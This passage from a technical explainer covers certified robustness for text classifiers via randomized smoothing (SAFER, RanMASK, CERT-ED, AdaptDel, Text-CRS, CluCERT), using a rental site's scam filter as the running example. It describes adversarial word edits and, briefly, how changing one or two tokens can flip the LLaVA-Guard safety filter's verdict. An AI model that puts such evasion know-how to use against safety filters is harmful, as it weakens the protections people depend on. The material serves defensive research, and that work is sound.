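Suppose the pools for "deposit" and "retainer" contain 100 words each and have 95 of them in common. If a scammer changes "deposit" to "retainer", 95% of the replacements that the system might draw are ones it might have drawn anyway. This share is the overlap of the two pools. For a word *w* with pool $P_w$ and a list of substitutes $S_w$, Ye and colleagues use the smallest overlap with any substitute:

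$$q_w = \min_{w' \in S_w} \frac{|P_w \cap P_{w'}|}{|P_w|}$$

A word and each of its substitutes must have pools of the same size, so that the original and altered messages have the same number of possible copies, all equally likely.

If the attacker changes several words, a copy can come from either message only if every replacement lies in the shared part of its pools. The system draws the replacements independently, so the share of such copies is at least the product of the overlaps. The base classifier gives each of these copies the same label whichever message it came from. Only the other copies can change the vote, and they make up at most

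$$q_X = 1 - \prod_{i} q_i$$

of the total. In the worst case, all of them vote for the correct label before the attack and for the runner-up after it. The correct label then loses $q_X$ of the votes and the runner-up gains $q_X$. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two labels' shares for the message, the condition for a certificate is therefore

$$p_A - p_B > 2\Big(1 - \prod_i q_i\Big)$$

For example, suppose 80% of the copies of a message vote "scam" and 20% vote "ordinary", a lead of 0.6, and each replaceable word has an overlap of 0.95. With six such words, the lead can shrink by 2(1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>) = 0.530, so the message gets a certificate. With seven, it can shrink by 0.603, so the message gets none. Words without substitutes have an overlap of 1 and don't affect the result. If the attacker can change only a limited number of words, the calculation includes only that many, starting with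 those with the smallest overlaps.

Ye and colleagues prove that this bound is the tightest possible if we know only the two shares about the base classifier, because for any pair of shares, some base classifier produces the worst case.

An overlap of 0.95 is too low for long texts. Even if every copy votes "scam", the condition fails once a text has more than 13 replaceable words. A review with 100 replaceable words needs an average overlap above 0.993. Ye and colleagues reach such values by linking each word to its synonyms, those words to their own synonyms, and so on, until they have a group of connected words. If the group has no more than 100 words, every member uses the whole group as its pool, so the overlap is exactly 1. In a larger group, each word's pool contains only the 100 members most similar to it. This limit keeps "good" from being replaced by "terrible" because a long chain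 of synonyms connects them.

### Estimating the vote

A message with 50 words and pools of 100 has 10<sup>100</sup> possible copies, so the system has to estimate the shares from a sample. An unlucky sample might make the lead look larger than it is. Ye and colleagues therefore require the estimated lead to exceed $2q_X$ by an extra margin:

$$\hat{p}_A - \hat{p}_B - 2q_X > 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta) + \ln k}{2n}}$$

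Here *n* is the number of copies, *k* the number of labels and $\delta$ the accepted chance of a false certificate. Ye and colleagues use 5,000 copies and a $\delta$ of 1%, which gives a margin of 0.046 for two labels. If the 0.8 and 0.2 in the six-word example are estimates, the left side is 0.070 and the message still gets its certificate, now at 99% confidence. With 1,000 copies, the margin would be 0.103 and the message would not get a certificate. Halving the margin takes four times as many copies.

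The 1% applies to each message separately. If the rental website checks 1,000 messages whose true lead is too small, up to about ten of them may get a certificate by chance.

### SAFER's results

On IMDB reviews, SAFER reached 87.35% certified accuracy with BERT as the base classifier, against an attacker who could replace every word that had a synonym on the list. With a CNN instead, it reached 81.16%, compared with 79.74% for Jia and colleagues' interval bounds under the same conditions. Most of the improvement therefore came from being able to use BERT.

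The method did much worse on Amazon reviews, which have five possible labels. It certified 24.92% of them correctly, and interval bounds certified 14.00%.

The size of the pools matters a great deal. Ye and colleagues varied it for the CNN on IMDB:

| Largest pool size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.89 |
| 50 words | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.16 |
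| 100 words | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.93 |
| 250 words | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.85 |
| 1,000 words | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.41 |

Two synonyms with small pools may have few replacements in common, which leaves many correct predictions without a certificate. Large pools overlap more, but they also contain words less similar to the original. With pools of 1,000 words, nearly every correct prediction gets a certificate, but the copies are so garbled that the classifier is wrong about a third of the time.

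The certificates cover only substitutes on the list the attacker is assumed to use, and a scammer won't keep to that list. Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, trained BERT with SAFER and attacked it with methods that aren't limited to SAFER's list. On IMDB, the model's accuracy was 91.8% on unaltered reviews and 23.8% under TextFooler. This doesn't contradict the 87.35%, because TextFooler considers up to 50 neighbors of each word and many of them are not on SAFER's list.

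### Copies with masked words

Masking removes the need for a list. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents RanMASK, which replaces a fixed share of the words in each copy with placeholders. In its original training, BERT learned to guess the words behind such placeholders, which helps it classify text with gaps.

If the system hides every word that the attacker changed, the copy is the same as one made from the original message. With *h* words in the message, *k* of them kept in each copy and *d* changed by the attacker, the share of copies that keep at least one changed word is

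$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}$$

The fraction of copies that keep no changed word is the number of ways to choose the kept words from the unchanged ones, divided by the number of ways to choose them from all the words. The remaining fraction, $\Delta$, keeps at least one changed word. In the worst case, the correct label loses the votes of all these copies, so the message gets a certificate if the label's original vote share $p$ satisfies $p - \Delta > 0.5$.

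The table shows what this requires for a 20-word message when each copy keeps four words.

| Words changed | Greatest loss of votes | Share of votes required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | More than 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.368 | More than 0.868 |
| 3 | 0.509 | More than 1.009 |

A share cannot exceed 1, so this bound cannot certify three changes. Keeping two words per copy would raise the limit to five changes, but the base classifier would then have to recognize a scam from only two words.

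Longer messages don't raise the limit by much if the system hides the same share of words. When it hides 90%, the chance of hiding all *d* changed words is about 0.9<sup>*d*</sup>, which falls below one half at seven words. A 200-word message can therefore get a certificate for at most six changes.

In return, the certificate covers any replacement for those words, whether the scammer writes "retainer", "dep0sit" or a word from another language. Zeng and colleagues regard this as the method's main advantage, because a defender rarely knows how an attacker will choose substitutes. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank documents rather than classify them.

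### A tighter bound that is no longer a proof

The simple bound assumes that every copy with a changed word used to vote for the correct label. If only a share $\beta$ of them did, the correct label can lose at most $\beta\Delta$. Zeng and colleagues prove this and use it to relax the condition to

$$p - \beta\Delta > 0.5$$

The value of $\beta$ depends on which words the attacker changes, which the defender doesn't know in advance. Zeng and colleagues estimated it for randomly chosen positions, found it was almost the same as *p*, and used *p* instead. In the 20-word example, this substitution lowers the required share from 0.700 to 0.625 for one changed word and from 0.868 to 0.792 for two. Three changes still can't be certified, because even a unanimous vote leaves only 0.491, below the one half needed.

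But using *p* for $\beta$ can produce false certificates. Averaged over all possible positions, $\beta$ exactly equals *p* for any classifier, because a random set of positions is equally likely to overlap with the kept words of any copy. The match that Zeng and colleagues found therefore doesn't show that $\beta$ is close to *p* for the positions an attacker would pick.

Suppose 82% of the copies of a 20-word message vote "scam", including every copy that keeps "deposit" or "today". The copies that keep at least one of those words make up 36.8% of the total. The relaxed condition gives 0.82 − 0.82 × 0.368 = 0.518, so the message gets a certificate for two changes. But if the scammer replaces those two words and all the affected copies switch to "ordinary", the "scam" share falls to 0.452 and the label changes. A builder who needs a proof should set $\beta$ to 1, which gives back the simple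 bound.

### How many words masking can cover

Zeng and colleagues tested several masking rates with RoBERTa as the base classifier. They used 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 5,000 to estimate its share, at 95% confidence. The table gives the largest number of changed words at which at least half of all test texts were both classified correctly and certified under the relaxed condition.

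| Words masked | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, words covered | SST, clean accuracy | SST, words covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | None |

The classifier can often identify a news item's topic from a tenth of its words, but a film review's verdict is easier to hide. If the verdict depends on the word "love" and the system hides 90% of the text, most copies won't show what the reviewer thought.

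Huang and colleagues reran RanMASK for *CERT-ED* and got slightly lower figures for AG News, where it covered changes to two words at a masking rate of 80% and four at 90%. Differences in training or a stricter bound could explain this. For a 38-word item with four words kept, covering five changed words requires a vote share of 0.946 under the simple bound but only 0.902 under the relaxed one.

Their results for spam are more relevant to a message filter. On a collection of emails averaging 228 words, masking 90% of the words gave a median certificate of six changed words and a clean accuracy of 97.65%, compared with 98.02% for an ordinary RoBERTa. Masking 95% raised the median to 11 words and lowered clean accuracy to 96.05%. Spam emails seem to contain so many signs of spam that masking most of the text barely lowers accuracy, but a short scam message on a rental website may contain fewer.

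Masking suits only the part of the site's specification that allows up to two arbitrary word replacements in messages of at least 50 words. If the system keeps five words of a 50-word message, two replacements can shift the vote share by at most 0.192, so a share above 0.692 is enough to certify the prediction. The site could separately use SAFER to certify predictions against unlimited synonym substitutions, but the two certificates wouldn't cover a scammer who swaps synonyms throughout a message and also misspells two words.

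### Voting can make attacks look weak

A smoothed classifier can score well under attack because voting can hide the effect of single edits, which has little to do with its certificates. TextFooler and similar attacks test whether an edit lowers the correct label's score. If nearly all the copies vote for that label, a single edit may leave its share of the votes at 100%, and the attack then has no signal for choosing edits.

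Zeng and colleagues showed this by averaging the base classifier's raw scores across the copies instead of counting votes. Raw scores change a little with every edit. SAFER's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler was 78.6% with votes and 26.1% with averaged scores. For RanMASK with only 5% of the words masked, it was 68.6% with votes and 13.2% with averaged scores. At that masking rate the certificates cover almost no changes, so the 68.6% figure was very misleading. With 90% of the words masked, the two figures were much closer, at 51.9% and 47.3%.

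The lower figures show that TextFooler's failures against the votes were poor evidence of robustness. These figures do not measure the voting system exactly, because averaging scores produces a slightly different classifier from counting votes. Zeng and colleagues recommend averaged scores for testing, though they expect votes to help in a deployed system.

### Noise in the middle of the network

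CISS (causal intervention by semantic smoothing), the system in which Zhao and colleagues combined interval bounds with BERT, leaves the words unchanged and adds noise to the output of a small encoder. If $s_i$ is the *i*-th number in that output for the original text and its interval runs from $\ell_i$ to $u_i$, the output moves at most

$$\hat{R} = \sqrt{\sum_i \max(u_i - s_i,\; s_i - \ell_i)^2}$$

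The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a share *p* of the noisy copies vote for the winning label, that label stays in the majority as long as the output moves less than

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. In the worst case, the two labels meet at a flat boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side of it, the center of the noise is 1.28 standard deviations away, so a shorter move cannot cross it. The text gets a certificate if $\hat{R}$ is no larger than *R*. Training includes a penalty for texts on which this condition fails or holds only narrowly.

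On IMDB reviews, an attack that searched for harmful combinations of the allowed substitutes lowered CISS's accuracy to 78.29%, just above its certified accuracy of 76.45%. The share of reviews that withstand every allowed change is probably between these two figures.

### Why published figures are hard to compare

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on IMDB, CISS reached a certified accuracy of 76.45% and SAFER reached 69.20%. The higher figure of 87.35% for SAFER comes from a different set of experiments, so it isn't directly comparable with the CISS result. The table shows the results from both sets.

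| Method | Ye and colleagues' tests | Zhao and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds with a CNN | 79.74% | 68.60% |
| SAFER with BERT | 87.35% | 69.20% |
| CISS with BERT | Not tested | 76.45% |

The main difference is in the lists of substitutes. Ye and colleagues allowed only words with a similarity of at least 0.8 out of 1. Zhao and colleagues used Jia and colleagues' longer lists, without the language model that removed poor fits. More substitutes give the attacker more options, so every method certifies fewer reviews.

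SAFER lost 18 points, while interval bounds lost 11. Zhao and colleagues think SAFER lost more because its pools connect many unrelated words, and longer lists create more such connections. On Yelp reviews, SAFER fell behind interval bounds, with 80.63% certified accuracy compared with 83.81%.

The required confidence also differed, at 99% for Ye and colleagues and 99.9% for Zhao and colleagues. RanMASK's results don't fit in the table because its certificates cover replacing a few words with any others, instead of replacing all words with listed alternatives. To compare these methods, a builder would need to run them on the same messages with the same replacement lists.

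### When the message may already be altered

A deployed filter receives messages that a scammer may already have edited. A certificate for the received message guarantees that every text in its perturbation set gets the same label. If the original message is in that set, the scammer's edits did not change the label.

The original is always in the set if every allowed edit can be undone by another allowed edit. SAFER requires its lists to meet this condition, and masking meets it automatically, since undoing three replacements takes three replacements. For edits that work in only one direction, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the set the defender needs as an inverse ball, which contains every text from which the attacker could have produced the received one. For example, if the attacker can only insert words, the defender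 needs a certificate for deletions.

A valid certificate doesn't guarantee that the label is correct. If the filter would have called the original scam "ordinary", a certified "ordinary" label only means that the scammer's edits didn't cause the mistake. Zargarbashi and colleagues report results for a smoothed classifier of news items. With one inserted word allowed, 89.3% of the items had a certificate, but only 84.7% were both certified and correctly classified, a share known as certified accuracy. About one certified item in twenty was wrong. Someone running a live filter can count its certificates immediately but can't calculate its certified accuracy until the labels have been checked.

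An attacker may also be able to remove the certificate without changing the label. In the earlier example with six replaceable words, the lead can shrink from 0.6 to 0.07, which preserves the "scam" majority but is too small to certify the altered message. If the altered message's words have the same overlaps as before, the original's lead must exceed $4q_X$ to guarantee that the altered message is also certified. A lead of 0.6 meets this standard for three replaceable words but not for six. If the site sends all uncertified messages to its reviewers, scammers can increase the reviewers' workload.

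Sampling can also overturn a narrow majority, because the certificate applies to the vote over all possible copies, while the filter uses only a sample. After the worst attack in the example, the share of all possible copies labeled "scam" is 0.535. A vote over 100 copies would fail to give "scam" a majority about a quarter of the time, and one over 1,000 copies about 1% of the time. If the filter draws new copies for each submission, a scammer could resend the same message until it gets through. The site can prevent this by storing its decision for each message, or by flagging any message without a clear majority.

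### The cost in model calls

An ordinary classifier needs one model call per message. To certify one prediction, SAFER needs 5,000 calls, RanMASK needs 6,000, and CISS needs more than 30,000 calls to BERT. If the rental website receives 10,000 messages a day, RanMASK needs 60 million calls to certify them all. A small classifier that handles 1,000 copies per second would take almost 17 hours to make those calls. Using a large language model as the base classifier would be too expensive for most companies.

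Some ways to reduce computation don't weaken the guarantee. The system can calculate $q_X$ or $\Delta$ from the message and the lists before it calls the model. If $2q_X$ is at least 1, or $\Delta$ is at least 0.5, no vote can lead to a certificate, so the system can skip the large sample. The site can also limit certificates to messages the filter labels as scams. Huang and colleagues found that deleting words was about three times faster than masking them, because the copies are shorter. *RS-Del*, also by Huang and colleagues, reports a proof that, for the same share of votes, deletion gives a tighter certificate against substitutions.

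Fewer copies may be enough if the votes are clear. With 99.9% confidence and a $\sigma$ of 1, a unanimous vote in CISS proves a safe distance of 3.5 with 30,000 copies and 2.0 with 300. Zhao and colleagues tried 300 copies at 95% confidence and certified 75.25% of IMDB reviews, 1.2 points below the full result. Certificates are easier to get at lower confidence, so the loss would probably have been larger at 99.9%.

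Moon and colleagues reduce the number of model calls needed to predict a label. Their system first takes a vote over a few noisy copies and tests whether the result could be chance. If two labels were equally likely, all five of five votes would go to a particular label only about 3% of the time. If the first vote is decisive, the system returns the label. Otherwise it makes many more copies and votes again. They expect unaltered texts to produce clear votes more often than attacked ones, so most of the computation should go to suspicious messages. This reduces the computation needed for classification, but a certificate still requires a reliable estimate of the vote.

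Zargarbashi and colleagues go further and replace most certificates with a faster approval rule called ProxC. Before deployment, they run the full certificate on a few hundred unaltered, unlabeled texts. They then set a threshold for the base classifier's confidence on a single noisy copy, so that the rule rarely approves a text that fails the full certificate. After deployment, approving a text takes one model call. Their main version still needs 50 calls to determine the label, so the total is 51 instead of 2,000.

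The rule gives a weaker guarantee than a certificate. On average, at most 5% of all future messages are both approved and given a label that an attack has changed. The share among approved messages can be higher. On AG News, with one inserted word allowed, the rule approved 70.7% of the items with a measured risk of 4.5%, while the full certificate covered 89.3%. With five insertions allowed, the rule approved only 4.5% of the items and the risk was 3.3%, so most of those approvals may have been unsound.

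Limiting the average error rate also isn't enough for a filter whose rare cases matter most. If 2% of the website's messages are scams, the rule could wrongly approve every one of them and stay within the 5% limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the risk can be higher for rare classes. They also assume that the attacker doesn't control what the unaltered messages look like, which is only partly true here because scammers write their own messages.

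The rule is safer for deciding how much computation to use on each message. Zargarbashi and colleagues also test a fallback mode that runs the full certificate on every input the rule rejects. On images, this reduced the average number of calls from 2,000 to 829. The approved texts still have only the average guarantee, so the website should use the fallback for messages labeled "scam" only if it can accept some false approvals among them. For the other messages, it could use the full certificate from the start.

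## Extending certificates to inserted and deleted words and to large language models

Certificates for synonym lists and masked words don't cover inserted words, because an extra word shifts the position of every word after it. For example, if a scammer adds "Please" to the start of "Send the deposit today or lose the flat", all eight original words move one place.

RanMASK replaces each hidden word with a placeholder, so every copy of the original message has eight slots and every copy of the longer one has nine. The two messages therefore have no copies in common, and the proof sets no limit on how many votes can change. The same happens if the scammer removes a word or adds a sentence.

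### Deleting words at random

In CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues solve this by deleting words without leaving placeholders. To make a copy, the system deletes each word independently with a fixed probability $p_{\text{del}}$, such as 90%, and joins the rest. If it deletes "Please" from the longer message, the remaining words could just as well have come from the original.

Suppose the attacker replaces *r* words. A copy contains none of them with probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$. As in SAFER's proof, the label is safe if the winner's lead is more than twice the share of the remaining copies, or $2(1 - p_{\text{del}}^r)$. Solving for *r* gives the number of edits that the certificate covers:

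$$r = \left\lfloor \log_{p_{\text{del}}} \frac{2 + \mu_{y'} - \mu_y}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Here $\mu_y$ is a lower confidence bound on the winner's share of the votes, $\mu_{y'}$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and the brackets mean rounding down. Huang and colleagues prove that no mix of *r* insertions, deletions and substitutions can do more harm in this calculation than *r* substitutions, so the formula covers all three kinds of edit.

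For example, suppose the system deletes 90% of the words, and the bounds are 0.95 for "scam" and 0.05 for "ordinary". The fraction is then 0.55. The certificate covers five edits, because 0.9<sup>5</sup> (0.590) is above that fraction and 0.9<sup>6</sup> (0.531) is below it. Even with a unanimous vote, the certificate could cover only six. Deleting 95% of the words would raise this maximum to 13, but the base classifier would receive half as many words.

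The rental website's specification allows two arbitrary word edits in messages of at least 50 words. At a deletion rate of 90%, certifying a message against these edits requires a vote share above 0.69, almost the same as masking requires for two replacements alone. The wider guarantee therefore requires almost no additional votes, as long as the base classifier handles shortened text as well as it handles masked text.

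### When the attacker only adds words

The certificate can cover many more edits if the attacker only adds words and the system checks the message it receives. Suppose 95% of the copies of a received message vote "ordinary", but the message might be a scam padded with 21 extra words. At a deletion rate of 90%, about 10.9% of the copies contain none of the padding. If the filter would have called the original a scam, at least half of those copies, or about 5.5% of all copies, would have to vote "scam". Only 5% of all copies did, so the padding cannot have changed the label. With 22 extra words, this argument no longer works.

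The limit falls to six added words for the same lead if the site starts with a known scam and wants to guarantee that future padding won't hide it. The copies that contain the padding don't exist yet, so the site has to assume that all of them will vote "ordinary". The higher limit of 21 applies to a live filter because it votes on the padded message, but not if the scammer also replaces a word.

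### How many edits the certificates cover

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on texts with randomly deleted words and tested it on five collections, including SpamAssassin emails, unreliable news (LUN) and satirical news (SatNews). They used 1,000 copies of each text to choose its label and another 4,000 to certify that label at 95% confidence. The table shows clean accuracy on the whole test set, followed by the median number of edits covered.

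| Dataset | Average words | Ordinary RoBERTa | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 91.7%, 3 edits | 87.8%, 3 edits | 25.1%, 0 edits |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2 edits | 85.6%, 3 edits | 68.0%, 6 edits |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8%, 6 edits | 97.8%, 10 edits | 84.2%, 25 edits |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3%, 6 edits | 96.1%, 10 edits | 86.9%, 19 edits |
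| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 93.2%, 5 edits | 92.1%, 8 edits | 85.8%, 16 edits |

Spam is again an easy case, with no loss of accuracy between 90% and 95% deletion. News items are too short for 99% deletion. At that rate, most copies of a 38-word item are empty or contain a single word, and the classifier does no better than guessing among the four topics.

Ten edits in a 270-word article are less than 4% of the words. An attacker can exceed ten edits by adding one sentence, such as "I viewed the flat yesterday and the owner seemed very honest", which has 11 words. As with masking, a longer document doesn't help much, because the maximum at 95% deletion is 13 edits for both a page and a book. On IMDB, the median certificate at that deletion rate covers three edits, while TextFooler changed about 13 words in a review of average length. These certificates also fall well short of covering the attack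 that worked best against Jev in Hu and colleagues' tests, which inserted a flawed argument for the wrong answer.

CERT-ED protects more texts against actual attacks than its certificates guarantee. On a sample of 1,000 IMDB reviews, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of an ordinary RoBERTa to 8.0% and that of CERT-ED to 54.0%. Surprisingly, CERT-ED did worse than RanMASK against BAE-I, an attack that inserts words, with accuracies of 71.1% and 81.9% respectively. Huang and colleagues attribute such results to CERT-ED's faster responses, which let an attack make more queries before the ten-minute limit. In a similar case on AG News, the CLARE attack made an average of 8,891 queries against CERT-ED and 4,253 against RanMASK. A fairer comparison would allow each attack the same number of queries against both defenses.

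### Deleting more words from longer texts

A fixed deletion rate is a compromise between short texts, which become unreadable, and long ones, which could lose more words without harm. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, make the rate depend on the length of the text. In their experiments, it is

$$\psi(x) = \max\left(p_{\text{min}},\; 1 - \frac{k}{|x|}\right)$$

where $|x|$ is the number of words and $p_{\text{min}}$ is the lowest rate allowed. Above that minimum, every text keeps *k* words on average. They choose *k* so that a text of average length gets the minimum rate. For emails averaging 228 words and a minimum of 90%, *k* is 22. A 100-word email keeps 10 words on average, and a 440-word email keeps 22, which is a deletion rate of 95%. If that rate were fixed, a unanimous vote could cover 13 edits instead of six.

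The proof is harder because an attacker who adds or removes words also changes the deletion rate. The same short copy can then be more likely to come from one version of the message than from the other. To limit the effect of this difference, the proof uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that both versions contain in the same order. It can relate the two votes only through copies made entirely from those words. It then assumes the worst case, in which the winning votes came from the copies that become rarest after the edit.

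The system repeats this calculation for each mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions, increasing the number of edits until it can no longer guarantee the label. Five edits can be split in only 21 ways, so the check is quick. The system doesn't have to check every altered text separately because the rate depends only on length, not on the words themselves. Two altered texts with the same length and the same amount of shared text therefore get the same bound.

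AdaptDel and a variant that tunes the deletion rate for each range of text lengths raised the average number of certified edits by more than 50% over earlier methods. Accuracy on unmodified text fell by at most two percentage points. The gains were largest for long texts, while results for the shorter half of the Yelp reviews were mixed.

Huang and colleagues also report that the number of texts covered by the median certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This number rises steeply with each extra edit, because the edit can involve any word at any position. In CERT-ED's spam results, going from one edit to ten multiplied the number of covered texts by about 10<sup>60</sup>, or between six and seven orders of magnitude per edit. At that rate, 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only four or five more edits.

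### Separate noise for each kind of edit

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses a different kind of random change for each type of edit. It represents a text as a fixed-length sequence of word vectors, with blanks in any unused places, so that every edit changes the vectors, their order, or both.

| Attacker's operation | Random change in the copies | What the certificate limits |
|---|---|---|
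| Synonym substitution | Replaces words with synonyms, choosing closer ones more often | How far down the synonym lists the replacements are, added up over all words |
| Reordering | Shuffles words within groups | How many places the words move, added up over all words |
| Insertion | Shuffles the whole text and adds normally distributed noise to the vectors | The movement of the words and the distance between old and new vectors |
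| Deletion | Shuffles the whole text and blanks out words at random | The movement of the words and the number of deleted words |

For example, in a 50-word text, a substitution limit of 200 is enough to replace every word with its fourth-closest synonym. A reordering limit of 100 is enough to move the first word to the end, because that word moves 49 places and the other 49 words move one place each, a total of 98.

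The table below gives the certified accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report for BERT at the lowest noise level, measured on 500 texts from each collection at 99.9% confidence.

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT, clean accuracy | Substitution | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Amazon | 94.4% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
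| IMDB | 91.5% | 89.6% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

These figures don't measure the same thing as CERT-ED's, although they look much better. The definition of certified accuracy sets no minimum for the limits, so a text can count as certified even if its certificate covers almost no change. Certified accuracy falls as the required limit rises, and beyond some point it drops abruptly to zero.

Zhang and colleagues report that Text-CRS has an average certified accuracy of 81.7% under five attacks, 64 points above SAFER. Most of this gap arises because SAFER certifies only substitutions, so it gets a zero for each of the other four attacks. Under TextFooler, the only attack both methods cover, Text-CRS averages 88.0% and SAFER 86.5%. The attack texts were also prepared against undefended models, which makes them a weak test of Text-CRS.

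In an appendix to *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues argue that Text-CRS's insertion and deletion certificates can't guarantee robustness to even one arbitrary edit for texts of more than two words. If an attacker deletes the first word of a 50-word text that fills all the available places, the other 49 words each move one place and the blank moves 49, for a total of 98, but Text-CRS can certify a total movement of at most 50 for this text.

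This objection seems to apply more to the calculated limit than to the classifier. For deletions, the words in each copy are completely shuffled, which gives the same possible results whatever order the text started in. Reordering should therefore not affect the vote, and the limit on the number of deleted words should be enough by itself. A builder could probably prove more than Text-CRS does, but the base classifier would have to work without word order, so it couldn't tell "the tenant pays the landlord" from "the landlord pays the tenant".

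Even with shuffling, the insertion certificate is inadequate because it also limits how far the new word's vector can be from the one it replaces, while a scammer can choose any word in the dictionary. With a distance limit of 2, BERT could withstand about 53% of random insertions drawn from the five nearest words and 11% of those drawn from the 50 nearest.

### Large language models as base classifiers

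In principle, smoothing also works with a large language model that a company reaches over the internet. CERT-ED trains RoBERTa on texts with missing words, but the company often can't train its model this way, so it has to make altered copies of the text that the model can handle without that training.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with synonyms. A language model ranks the words in a text by importance, and the system keeps a fixed number of them. It then makes 1,000 copies, replacing some of the remaining words with synonyms from WordNet and similar sources. The system groups the copies by meaning, discards all but the largest group, and has GPT-3.5 classify the rest. Choosing synonyms from lists made the whole process about 6.8 times as fast as an earlier method that had a language model fill the gaps.

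CluCERT covers an average of 3.51 word substitutions on AG News, 1.58 on SST-2, and 1.16 on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems. RanMASK covers an average of 2.78, 1.24 and 0.80 on the same shortened texts. None of these certificates covers insertions or deletions.

The guarantee itself is doubtful. It covers a number of substitutions in the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full message. Changing one word in the full message might lead the language model to keep different words, so one edit could become several. Wang and colleagues also use the observed vote share in place of an unknown worst-case factor, a shortcut like the one that can produce false certificates for RanMASK.

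CluCERT's proof also assumes that if the system replaces every word the attacker changed, the original and altered messages produce the same copy. But the system replaces words with synonyms, and synonyms for "deposit" are different from synonyms for "form", so the replacement still depends on what the attacker wrote. The assumption would hold if the system filled the gaps without looking at the words it removed. Discarding copies is also a problem, because an edit could change which group is the largest. Without a proof that deals with both problems, CluCERT's figures are better read as estimates of robustness than as certificates.

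Certification is harder still when a model takes a second kind of input. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter that is a large model reading text and images together. They test it on pairs of text and images, from a collection of hateful memes, that look safe separately but are unsafe together. Their attacker can add tokens to the end of the text and slightly alter the image.

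With separate certificates for the text and the image, an attacker could stay within both limits and still change the label, because the two changes work together. Delattre and colleagues therefore calculate the worst case for the combined change. To make each copy, they add random noise to the image and randomly replace a quarter of the tokens in the part of the text where the attacker may add something.

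On 100 pairs for which at least one of the methods Delattre and colleagues compared gave a useful certificate, the joint certificate covered an average of 3.07 added tokens, compared with 3.26 for a certificate that ignored the image. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, the joint certificate's average fell to 0.33, so it gave at least two thirds of the pairs no protection against even one changed token. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two tokens is often enough to turn an unsafe prompt into a safe one. Random replacements throughout the text cause the same problem because they can destroy the meaning the filter needs.

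These certificates also use a very low threshold instead of a majority vote. The filter flags a pair if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies, or about one in 22,000, look unsafe. An attacker has to make almost every copy look safe to get past it, so the certificate can cover several tokens, more than it could with a majority vote. The low threshold is practical only if a noisy copy of a harmless pair almost never looks unsafe, since even rare mistakes would trigger false alarms.

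### What changes with a larger model

The main practical difference is computing time. CERT-ED takes about 3.3 seconds to certify an email from the spam collection on one Nvidia A100, a graphics processor for data centers. At that speed, one processor could certify the rental website's 10,000 daily messages in about nine hours. Delattre and colleagues' joint certificate uses 10,000 model runs and takes about 500 seconds per pair on the newer H100. Certifying 10,000 pairs a day would require 58 of these processors. A faster version for text alone takes about 44 seconds and would still require five or six.

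CluCERT uses 1,000 copies of each message. A company that pays for each call to an outside model would therefore pay for up to 10 million calls a day to certify 10,000 daily messages, not counting the calls that rank the words. It could certify a small sample to see how stable its filter is, but the other messages would have no certificates.

A certificate for a large language model no longer applies if the provider updates the model, because the proof compares votes from the same base classifier. Budgets may count tokens instead of words, and a rare or misspelled word can use up several tokens. The random changes must not alter the filter's instructions, or some copies would give the model a different task. In their tests, Delattre and colleagues leave the safety policy unchanged.

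### Rewritten messages

None of these methods certifies a classifier against free paraphrase. A scammer could rewrite "Send the deposit today or lose the flat" as "You'll have to pay up front this afternoon, otherwise someone else gets the place". The demand is the same, but the sentences are 13 word edits apart, more than twice the maximum that CERT-ED can cover at a deletion rate of 90%. "Send the form today or lose the flat", which could be an honest reminder, is only one edit from the original. *AdaptDel* acknowledges this mismatch, calling edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

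Raising the edit budget wouldn't solve the problem, because a certificate for 13 arbitrary edits would require the filter to give the same label to every message within that distance. For an eight-word message, that includes every possible message of up to 13 words. A useful certificate for paraphrase would have to cover distant texts with the same meaning and exclude close ones with a different meaning.

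Having a language model paraphrase each message many times and taking a vote could make the filter more stable, but a certificate would also require a proven minimum for how much the paraphrases of the original overlap with those of the scammer's version. For synonym lists, the system can count the shared replacements, and for deletion it can calculate the chance that every changed word is removed. Nobody has a comparable minimum for every rewriting that a scammer might think of. The rental website therefore has to rely on testing its filter with rewritten scams produced by people or language models.

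## Keeping highlights stable when the prediction stays the same

Label certificates don't cover the highlights, so an attacker can still mislead a reviewer by changing the highlights on a message whose "scam" label is certified. A system that shows highlights to people needs a separate measure of how much an attacker can change them, and separate defenses.

### Measuring how far the highlights move

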